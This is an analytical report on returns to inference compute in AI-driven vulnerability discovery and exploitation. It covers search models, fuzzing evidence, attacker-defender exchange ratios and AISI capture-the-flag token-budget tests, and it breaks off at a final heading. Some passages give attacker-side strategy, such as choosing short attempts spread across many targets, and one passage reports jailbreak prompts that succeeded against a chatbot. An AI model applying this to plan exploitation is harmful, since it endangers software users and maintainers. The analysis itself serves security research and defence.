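# Returns to inference compute in AI vulnerability discovery and exploitation

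## How AI agents turn compute into vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security. An exploit is a working program or input that uses the flaw to do this, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. For decades people have looked for vulnerabilities by reading code or by running fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. AI agents now do this work too. An agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure.

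An agent costs more the longer it runs because it uses more inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model rather than to train it. People usually measure inference compute in dollars or in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes one automated run that validated 948 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote patches for them, for $1.2 million. An attacker with the same model and the same money could run the same search and keep the results secret. Security therefore depends on how much each additional dollar of compute gets attackers and defenders.

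### One agent's search

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's simple procedure for finding vulnerabilities with the model, which the company announced in April 2026. The researchers put the target program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection, and give the agent a paragraph of instructions that amounts to "find a security vulnerability".

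The agent reads code until it finds a possible flaw. For example, the program may take a length from a file and copy that many bytes into a buffer, and the agent sees no check that they fit. To test the hypothesis that this is a bug, the agent builds an input that should trigger it, runs the program on that input and reads the result. If nothing breaks, the agent adds debugging output, revises the hypothesis, or gives it up and reads on. Each attempt (one independent run from a fresh start) ends either with a statement that the agent found no bug or with a bug report, a test input and the steps to reproduce the failure.

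Agents use most of their tokens in the early part of this loop. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) classified every model request in 200 runs on CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source C and C++ programs. The runs averaged nearly 4 million tokens each. Locating and understanding code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about a suspected flaw and how to trigger it took another 17.3%. The combined share of about 60% is more reliable than the split between the two activities, because corrections to the labels had moved about 12 percentage points from the first to the second.

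In 38 of the 200 runs, the agent never got a result back from a test input, so its answer was only a guess. All 38 failed, accounting for more than half of the 67 failures. This doesn't prove that earlier testing would have saved them, because an agent that understands the code quickly also reaches its first test quickly.

### Why a crash is worth so much

When a test input makes a program mishandle memory, a tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program at the faulty access and reports it. These reports are almost never false alarms. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 such bugs, found by the earlier model Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 proved real. Capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that an agent solves by retrieving a hidden string (the flag) from a vulnerable system, are even simpler to check. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) accepts an attempt only if its string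 matches the flag exactly.

Extra attempts are useful when their results are easy to confirm. If 99 attempts fail and one crashes the program, somebody has to look at only one result, and the failures use only tokens. The harness can also use this confirmation to decide when to stop. *CyberEvolver* (2026), for example, ends a series of attempts as soon as one captures the flag. Without easy confirmation, 100 attempts may yield 100 plausible reports that somebody must read. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this problem from when the internet infrastructure company ran Mythos Preview and other models on its own code. Findings hedged with "possibly" or "could in theory" far outnumbered the solid ones. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent tests in which models that caught nearly every real bug also reported convincing but nonexistent flaws in code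 that was already patched and correct.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much models gain from being told whether their answers are right, though not in security. Models could answer each question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, any number of times. Repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told each time whether they were right, and by 9.3 points without that feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same feedback made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because an agent at a command line can run its own work and see the result.

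A crash alone does not prove that an agent found the intended flaw. The evidence is stronger if the same input does not crash the repaired version of the program. Lu and Chen found that OpenAI's Codex agent, without added tools, crashed the vulnerable version in eight of ten tasks, and in five of those the input did not crash the repaired version. Severity is even harder to check because it depends on how people deploy the software. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a set of 27 findings in which 14 severity ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high.

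### Three ways to spend more

An operator can use more compute to make each attempt longer, run more attempts, or have the agent reason more at each step. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls the first approach serial and the second parallel.

Using more compute serially means raising the token budget, the most tokens an agent may use in one attempt. A larger budget gives the agent room to recover from a wrong turn, but a long attempt can outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Harnesses handle this through compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. In the experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, the model wrote this summary once the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Summaries lose information, so compaction risks discarding earlier findings. Cloudflare estimates that a single session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully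 covers perhaps 0.1% of it before compaction starts.

Using compute in parallel means starting many agents, each from scratch. Cloudflare typically ran about fifty at once, each assigned one class of attack and one part of the code. Anthropic first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned agents to different files, starting with the most promising, so that they would not find the same bug hundreds of times. Searching different places in this way differs from making repeated attempts at one task, though both are called parallel compute.

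Reasoning per step is the text a model writes before each action. This text counts towards the token budget, so more reasoning per step leaves fewer steps. McFadyen and colleagues fixed the limit at 16,000 tokens per call because scores on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peak at that level.

The same team compared one long attempt with ten attempts of a tenth the length, keeping the total budget fixed, on five benchmarks, none of them in security. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts scored 60.6% and the long attempt 41.7%. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the short attempts scored 72.0% and the long attempt 65.7%, but the short attempts pulled ahead only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each short attempt ended before it had got far enough. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget.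 Searching a program for flaws looks more like a command-line task than an exam, since each step builds on the last, so the depth of each attempt probably matters there too.

### The arithmetic of more attempts

The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

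pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%), the chance of at least one success is about 51% after 14 attempts and about 90% after 45. Each attempt adds less than the one before. The first adds 5 percentage points, the fifteenth adds 2.4 and the forty-sixth adds 0.5.

Using the same p for every task is a strong assumption. If an agent's average success rate over 100 tasks is 5%, it may have a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt, in which case 45 attempts at each would solve about 90 of them. Or it may always solve five tasks and never solve the other 95, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Real bugs fall between these extremes, since some are far easier to find than others.

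Measured curves are often log-linear instead, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same absolute gain. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports roughly this pattern between success rate and tokens per attempt. It gives the example of a model that goes from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

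A plateau is where a curve has stopped rising meaningfully. McFadyen and colleagues say a curve has plateaued when, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the doubling added less than about 0.3 points. A plateau is a property of the model and harness together, because a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can flatten a curve that would otherwise have kept rising.

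Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, the expected cost per success is the price of an attempt divided by p. At $10 an attempt and a 5% chance of success, that is $200, regardless of the number of attempts. Failures have to be counted because nobody knows beforehand which attempt will succeed. One of Anthropic's runs found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD for under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

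The harness can move this figure a great deal. In the study by Lu and Chen, two agents built on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried the same ten tasks. OpenCode solved all ten for $8.58, or 86 cents per success. The agent from the Cybench benchmark solved five for $49.34, nearly $10 per success. (Each agent tried each task once, so the exact gap means little.)

Cost per success also depends on the token budget for each attempt. AISI found that on hard tasks, cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because very short attempts almost never succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already made a mistake they can't recover from.

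### Five tasks that share the name "hacking"

Published figures on AI and security cover at least five different tasks.

| Task | What counts as success | How an agent can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Pointing to code that really is unsafe | Hard to check by reading alone |
| Proving it | An input that makes the program fail | Run it and look for the crash |
| Exploiting it | Access or control that the attacker should not have | Run it and see whether access follows |
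| Chaining steps through a network | Reaching a distant goal by way of several machines | Each step shows its own result, the goal only at the end |
| Patching | The flaw is gone and everything else still works | Rerun the crashing input, then test the rest of the program |

A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and poor at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 found many real bugs in Firefox, but when Carlini and colleagues asked it to turn bugs in the browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test, which according to Help Net Security consisted of five attempts at each of 50 known flaws. Those 250 trials tested only exploitation, because the models started from flaws that somebody had already found.

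Attacks on networks need longer runs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows an agent 150 steps to exploit a web application and 500 to move on through the internal machines behind it. AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, and reports that no model did so on a budget below 30 million tokens.

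A reported price can cover several tasks. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts OpenAI's Linux run at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability, which covered discovery, validation, an assessment of exploitability and a draft patch. An attacker would need to pay less for the exploit alone. Remediation, the whole process from report to protected user, costs more because people must still review, release and install the patch before it protects anyone. Draft patches can also be wrong. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few went out that fixed the original bug but broke something else.

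### The exchange ratio

The exchange ratio is the number of units of defensive compute needed to offset one unit of attacking compute at a stated level of risk. Suppose, as a toy case, that a program has a single flaw. The defender goes first and makes n attempts, each with a chance q of ending in an installed fix. The attacker then makes m attempts, each with a chance p of producing an exploit if the flaw is still there. The attacker succeeds with probability

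(1 − q)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^m].

Suppose p and q are both 5%, all attempts cost the same, and the risk is held at 10%. The defender then needs 32 attempts against 14 attacking attempts, and 40 against 28. That is eight more defensive attempts for 14 more attacking ones, an exchange ratio of about 0.6. If the attacker doubles again, to 56, the defender needs only four more attempts and the ratio drops to about 0.15, because an attacker who is already almost sure to find whatever remains gains little from trying more. If q is instead 1%, perhaps because most fixes stall in review, the step from 14 to 28 attacking attempts requires 40 more defensive attempts, a ratio of nearly 3. The ratio therefore depends on how steep each side's curve is at its current number of attempts, and it can't be calculated from the attacker's curve alone.

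Attackers and defenders may get similar returns to compute, since Carlini and colleagues attribute the advances in both patching and exploiting to the same general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. Success rose with the budget on Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, but a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, which tests agents on the work of a security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions). Watching for intruders is a different job from repairing code, so this result doesn't settle whether returns differ between attackers and defenders more generally.

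## What search theory and fuzzing predict

The toy calculation of the exchange ratio was for a program with one flaw and a fixed chance of finding it on each attempt. Real programs contain many flaws, and some take thousands of times more searching to find than others. This difference alone makes returns diminish, even when later attempts are as good as the first.

### A model with unequal bugs

Suppose that a search with budget B, counted in dollars, tokens or hours, finds bug i with probability

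1 − exp(−λ_i B).

This is pass@k for a very large number of very small attempts. The rate λ_i measures how easy bug i is to find, and 1/λ_i is the average budget needed to find it. A bug with a rate of 0.001 per dollar takes $1,000 of searching on average, though a lucky search may find it within the first $50.

How many bugs a search finds depends on the mix of rates. A simple assumption is that the rates lie evenly on a log scale, so that a program has as many bugs costing between $1,000 and $2,000 as between $1 million and $2 million. Let c be the number of bugs per unit of ln λ, and let the rates run from λ_min (the hardest bug) to λ_max (the easiest). The expected number of finds is the sum of the individual probabilities, which is the integral of c(1 − exp(−λB))/λ from λ_min to λ_max. Over a wide range of budgets this is very close to

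c(ln(λ_max B) + 0.577).

Each doubling of B therefore adds c·ln 2 bugs, whatever B was before. A search of size B finds nearly every bug with a rate well above 1/B and almost none with a rate well below it. Doubling the budget moves that frontier along by one doubling of difficulty, and every such step contains the same number of bugs. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which corrects for the blurred edge of the frontier.)

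For example, suppose a program has ten bugs per doubling of difficulty, so c is about 14.4. If the average cost of finding a bug ranges from $100 for the easiest to $100 million for the hardest, the program has about 199 bugs.

| Spent so far | Expected bugs found | Expected cost of the next bug |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 75 | $690 |
| $100,000 | 108 | $6,900 |
| $1 million | 141 | $70,000 |
| $10 million | 173 | $770,000 |
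| $100 million | 196 | $19 million |

In the middle of the range, the next bug costs about B/c, which is proportional to total spending so far. After $1 million, the average bug has cost about $7,100 and the next one will cost ten times that. An average price, such as the figure of about $1,280 per vulnerability in OpenAI's Linux run, is therefore a poor guide to what one more vulnerability would have cost.

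The formula holds while B is much larger than 1/λ_max and much smaller than 1/λ_min, which in the example means from roughly $1,000 to $10 million. With a smaller budget, even the easiest bugs are mostly unfound, so doubling the budget nearly doubles the number found. With a larger budget, only a few bugs are left to find, so the curve flattens.

The easy bugs can also run out if somebody has already searched the code. Suppose the developers spent $1 million and fixed all 141 bugs they found. A newcomer using the same method with $100,000 would have found 108 bugs in the untouched program, but can now expect to find only 1.4. After an earlier search of size B₀, the expected number of bugs from a new search of size B is c·ln(1 + B/B₀). The number of bugs a searcher finds can therefore rise steeply with spending on neglected code but barely rise on well-tested code.

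Diminishing returns also favour searching many programs. In the example, $1 million spent on one program finds 141 bugs, while $100,000 spent on each of ten similar programs finds about 1,080. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) argues that fuzzers find bugs faster by searching many programs than by searching one deeply, though they may miss the deeper bugs. An attacker who will accept any victim can search this way, but a maintainer responsible for one program can't.

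### What fuzzers showed

Böhme and Falk (2020) provide the best-known evidence for a curve of this shape in *Fuzzing*. They collected more than four CPU-years of data by running two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs. Both fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and mutate it further. Böhme and Falk plotted additional discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines and got nearly straight lines. For vulnerabilities and crashes, the line explained at least 97% of the variation. Each new discovery therefore required multiplying the number of machines by some factor, which they call an "exponential cost."

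Finding the same bugs sooner takes much less additional compute than finding new ones. Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time to reach the same set of crashes in Google's OSS-Fuzz programs from nearly six hours to under a minute. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the known bugs, but running them all for the original time may turn up only one new bug.

The speed-up in the second result follows arithmetically from how Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines. They divided every time stamp in the records of single runs by 512, assuming that machines can share their findings instantly. The logarithmic growth in new discoveries is an empirical finding, since it depends on when the fuzzers found things. But the vulnerability data came from 25 programs, and LibFuzzer stopped at the first crash in each, so the curve mostly shows how difficulty varies between programs.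 The evidence about a single program comes from code coverage, which measures how much of the program the inputs reach. An input must reach a bug to expose it, but can reach it without exposing it. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by other researchers in which coverage also grew roughly logarithmically.

Böhme and Falk explain the line as the model above does. The chance of finding a particular bug grows almost in proportion to the number of machines until it reaches about 63%, then levels off. On a log scale, the chance looks like a step from near zero to near one. If the steps for many bugs fall at different places along the scale, they add up to a straight line. In a simulation, Böhme and Falk gave each bug a chance of 2^(−X), with X drawn uniformly between 0 and 32. With 1,000 bugs, the total found rose in a straight line, and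 the model gives a slope of about 31 bugs per doubling. With a single bug, the total rose exponentially along the log scale. They note that the law also fails when all bugs are equally hard to find.

They give a hypothetical example in which Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find another five. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice Google's number, finds at least one at about 15% or less. That looks too low, because five bugs over a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling, which would make the chance closer to 50%.

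For three of the six programs fuzzed with AFL, coverage did not grow linearly even when the number of machines grew exponentially. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of AFL's coverage map than eight did. On the library libxml2, coverage suddenly rose again, and when those runs were extended to three months, it grew in two separate straight phases. Coverage that has levelled off can therefore rise again if the fuzzer reaches a new part of the program.

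Coordination also affects how much parallel fuzzers find. In a preliminary experiment that actually ran up to 32 fuzzers at once, those that shared their useful inputs covered far more code than those that did not. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated parallel fuzzing sped up by more than the number of machines, and suggests that the law might therefore not hold. But the number of bugs found would still grow with the logarithm of the number of machines. If doubling the machines multiplied the effective search by 2.5 instead of 2, each doubling would add about a third more bugs than it would without the extra speedup.

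### Why a lone attacker can find what a large defender missed

Older research on software reliability found the same curve from the defender's side. The chance that one bug survives t random tests falls exponentially, as exp(−E_i t), where E_i is the share of tests that the bug affects. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) set out to explain why the failure rate of a large system nevertheless falls only as k/t for some constant k, as an earlier study of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found. A team that wants software to run 10,000 hours between failures must test it for at least about that long.

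In their derivation, the many exponentials add up to k/t. Testing removes the easy bugs quickly and leaves a long tail of bugs that each cause failures rarely but together cause them often. This result comes from a distribution with density k/ε at failure rate ε, which is the log-even spread again. If the program starts with N₀ bugs, about N₀ − k·log t remain after t tests. The derivation applies when there are far more tests than original bugs but far fewer tests than possible inputs to the program.

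The IBM data only partly fit this. The density was proportional to 1/ε among bugs with low failure rates, but closer to 1/ε^1.5 among those with higher rates. With that steeper density, the number of bugs found would grow as the square root of the budget, so each doubling would add about 41% to the total. Early returns may therefore be better than logarithmic growth would give.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses the long tail to argue that a defender has to find nearly every bug, because an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. In its example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug in the first year. Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours and finds about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only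 1%. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from his inputs.)

Anderson gives every bug the same difficulty, which is the case where the logarithmic law fails. His conclusion still holds when difficulty varies, provided that enough bugs are just slightly too hard for the defender to have found. Suppose the same million bugs are spread evenly on a log scale between one hour and a billion hours, and both men use the same method, with Brian going first. In a year, Paddy finds about five bugs that Brian missed. With only ten bugs per doubling, as in the earlier example, Paddy's chance of finding even one is about 0.14%.

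Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred helpers, who together would still spend far fewer hours than Brian has. One fix may remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might do for stack overflows. Or the security-critical part of the system may be small enough to search completely. The last two change the number of bugs rather than the effort spent finding them, and both would help a defender who has reached the part of the curve where each new bug is hard to find. Anderson also jokes that Brian would send so many reports that the vendor would stop reading them. The calculation treats every bug Brian finds as fixed at once.

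Searchers also differ in how quickly they find the same bug. Brady and colleagues observe that when software has become reliable for one tester, a second tester often finds important bugs quickly, because each tester concentrates on certain kinds of input. Paddy is therefore more likely to find a bug Brian has missed if he searches differently from Brian, whatever their budgets.

### Repeated sampling of language models

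Researchers first measured this kind of curve for language models on mathematics and programming problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured the share solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average gain of about five percentage points per doubling. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Many of the curves were close to log-linear, and the paper fitted them with exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model and task.

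As with bug reports, these gains depend on answers that are easy to confirm. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When the final answer was chosen by voting or by a scoring model, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the unsolved share of a problem set shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts k, roughly k^(−b), even though the chance that every attempt fails on any one problem drops exponentially. The paper confirms the exponential drop with data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to elicit forbidden answers from chatbots, each tried many times. The decline across the whole set is slower because the set contains many problems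 that the model very rarely solves. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the number of problems with a very small success rate p follows p^(b−1) near zero.

The log-even model is the limiting case where b reaches zero. Its tail is so heavy that the total grows only logarithmically, and the model needs a maximum bug difficulty to keep the number of bugs finite. If b is 0.3, each doubling of attempts removes about 19% of what is still unsolved. The theory also covers cases without a tail, such as Llama 3 8B, where attacks succeeded on every forbidden prompt within the permitted attempts and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

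An evaluator can therefore, in principle, forecast the rest of the curve by estimating the spread of success rates from a small sample. In tests on synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting the curve directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to do the same with 1 to 100 attempts per problem. Forecasts are weak for problems that no attempt has solved, because the success rate may be tiny or zero. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, every Pythia model scored zero on the programming-contest problems after 10,000 attempts.

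### Where agents depart from the model

A fuzzer makes billions of nearly random attempts, each using little compute. An agent makes far fewer attempts, and they all reflect the tendencies of one model. Repeated runs of an agent show how well the fuzzing curve applies to it.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) asked an agent to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel flaws from their patches, and the gains from repeated runs flattened almost immediately. One run succeeded on 56 flaws, two runs together on 63 and three on 64, and further runs added nothing. If the flaws' difficulty had been spread evenly on a log scale, the third run would have added about four rather than one. Most flaws were either within the agent's ability or far beyond it. This may be partly because the task was to trigger known flaws rather than discover new ones.

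A harness can also exclude some flaws from the search. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents judge only places in the code that match rules drawn from past fixes. One-off design flaws and configuration errors are outside its scope, so the rate of finding them is close to zero and repeated runs would add almost nothing.

Two fresh runs of the same model can be statistically independent and still find and miss the same bugs, because the model is likely to find some bugs and unlikely to find others, though researchers often describe such runs as correlated. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times with each of five configurations of Claude models. Of 158 matches with the reference list, 134 appeared in all five runs. On the largest application, the best configuration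 missed every listed path-traversal flaw (which lets a user read or delete files outside the permitted folder) in all five runs. Snyk sells the scanner that produced the reference list, and the scoring required only the right type of flaw, not the right line, which makes repeated matches easier. Even so, repeating a scan adds little when the model misses the same flaws each time.

Agreement is sometimes lower. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same model shared between 35% and 83% of their combined confirmed findings, depending on the model. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave each combination of agent, application and attack setting two attempts. Of the 77 combinations that produced a working exploit, 47 did so on both attempts and 30 on only one. A second attempt therefore made success more likely, but when both attempts succeeded, they almost always exploited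 the same vulnerability.

In the model, a bug's rate also stays constant throughout a run. A real agent has almost no chance of proving a flaw before it has read the relevant code, and a better chance once it understands the program. Late in a run, its chance may fall again if it is pursuing a mistake. Dividing a fixed budget among short attempts can therefore help or hurt, as the AISI comparisons on command-line tasks showed, although it would make no difference in the model. Returns can still be roughly logarithmic when an agent learns within a run. AFL and LibFuzzer also build on what they have found, and their curves were close to straight. Harnesses that pass notes from one attempt to the next resemble the fuzzers that shared their inputs, so they may get a steeper curve than the isolated attempts that Brown and colleagues measured.

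The largest departure is that a new model changes every λ, in the simplest case by the same factor. Brown and colleagues found something close to this within model families, where the curves had similar slopes and differed mainly by a sideways shift. Under the log-even model, multiplying every λ by the same factor doesn't change long-run security. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) shows that making every bug easier to find, for testers and attackers alike, leaves the failure rate after a given amount of testing unchanged. The defender removes more bugs, but the attacker finds the remaining ones more easily, and the two effects cancel.

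But that result assumes that all the testing used the new method, which is false on the day a new model appears. In the earlier example, the program's developers spent $1 million and fixed the bugs they found. A newcomer who then spent $100,000 on the same model could expect to find 1.4 bugs, but with a model that finds every bug 100 times faster, the newcomer could expect about 33. Until the developers repeat their search with the new model, their earlier spending protects them much less than it did.

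A newer model can get better at finding one kind of flaw and worse at finding another. In the tests by Tal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 never reported the listed cross-site request forgery flaws, which let one website trigger actions on another in a user's name. Opus 4.7 reported them every time, but its detection of cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser, fell from 100% to 70%. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models a related possibility, in which more creative search methods start more slowly but keep finding vulnerabilities for longer, without exhausting the supply. Like Brady's second tester, a newer model used in that way can find bugs in code that the previous model had searched until it found almost nothing.

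## Controlled tests of success against token budget

An agent may not follow the fuzzers' nearly logarithmic curve, because it can learn or go wrong within a single run. To measure its curve, testers need to give several models the same tasks, set the token limit far above the usual one, and record how many tokens each success took. AISI has published most such tests in security.

### Raising the limit to 50 million tokens

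Evaluators usually cap the steps, tokens, time or money an agent may use on a task, which limits the cost of testing and makes results easier to compare. Until late 2025 the caps rarely changed the results, because many models stopped improving early when they lost track of their work or could not recover from a failure. In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, checked whether this was still true. Each used part of its private task set to test models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (one turn is roughly one response from the model and the action that follows). Both used compaction or a similar method.

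Success rose with the budget for both groups of models, but more for the newer ones, which productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical test settings allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That increase is 2.3 doublings, so each doubling added an average of about 3.4 percentage points of newly solved tasks. If the set was about as large as the 71-task suite in AISI's later work, 8% is five or six tasks. AISI says its samples are large enough to show that success rises with the budget, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also could not separate the harness's contribution to the gain from the model's.

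The individual runs were cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Irregular's averages went from under $1 on easy challenges to about $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few hard ones near $100. Most of AISI's runs probably ended well before the limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which would make 50 million tokens cost more than $40. (Cheaper models in the March study would also have lowered the average.)

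### Where cost per success is lowest

The dip in cost per success on hard tasks appeared in both organisations' results. A log-linear curve produces such a dip by itself. Suppose success begins at a budget t₀ and then rises as a·ln(t/t₀), where t is the budget per attempt and a is a constant. If nearly every attempt fails and uses its whole budget, the tokens spent per success are

t / (a·ln(t/t₀)).

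The average number of tokens per success is lowest when ln(t/t₀) = 1, or at about 2.7 times the budget where successes begin. This is long before the model has solved everything it can.

AISI's example of a model that goes from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million gives a sense of the size of this effect. AISI chose these numbers to make a point about risk thresholds and did not present them as measurements. A log-linear curve through the two points reaches 0% success at about 1.05 million tokens.

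| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 2.9 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

The last figure is too high because attempts that succeed early stop early. Correcting for this lowers it to about 130 million, still more than three times the minimum. An attacker who can choose among a thousand targets would do best with attempts of about 3 million tokens, moving on after each failure. Anyone who has to search one particular hard program may need the long attempts.

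### Seventy-one flag tasks and one network

McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to more models, using data that AISI had already collected. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Five of the ten also attempted The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Models had five attempts at each task and five at the network.

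An attempt at a flag task scores one or zero, while an attempt at the network scores the share of its 32 steps completed. The curve y(t) is the average score that attempts reach within t tokens. It can't fall, because a success stays counted. The score at 2 million tokens comes from runs that had 50 million available, and an agent that knew it had only 2 million might have worked differently.

To judge whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope at the cap:

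g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2).

The numerator is the gain over the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it to percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that went from 60% at 25 million tokens to 61.5% at 50 million would have a slope of about 5. A slope below 1 counts as a plateau.

All ten models' success rates on the flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, but a model needed only two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens to count as still rising. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 attempts in total, so one success in that range gives a slope of 0.94 and two give 1.9. The newest model, Mythos Preview, probably had little room left to rise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt with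 a limit of only 2.5 million tokens.

On the network, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off. A plateau is a stricter finding here because five runs of 32 steps make 160 steps, and one extra step in one run would have given a slope of about 2. Neither model can therefore have completed another step in any run after the first 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

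The structure of the two tests may explain part of the difference. The flag tasks are separate, so an agent that can't solve one may still solve the next, and the overall curve is smoother because the tasks vary in difficulty. In the network, each step depends on the one before it, so an agent that can't get past one step makes no further progress, however many tokens remain.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* also compares the tokens a task requires with the time a skilled person would need. It used 78 flag tasks and 211 software-engineering tasks from the research group METR, and took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any agent, for each task. The tokens required rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which implies that a task that takes a person twice as long needs 60% to 100% more tokens. AISI adds that a one-minute task takes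 thousands of tokens and an hour-long task millions. That is a steeper rise than the exponent allows, so I would use neither for a forecast. If a suite contains tasks of many lengths, each increase in the budget makes more of them solvable, much as each doubling of a fuzzing budget reaches slightly harder bugs.

The budget therefore also affects how capable a model appears. AISI reports an "80% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. At the frontier it rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI said in May 2026 that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours.

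### What newer models do with the same tokens

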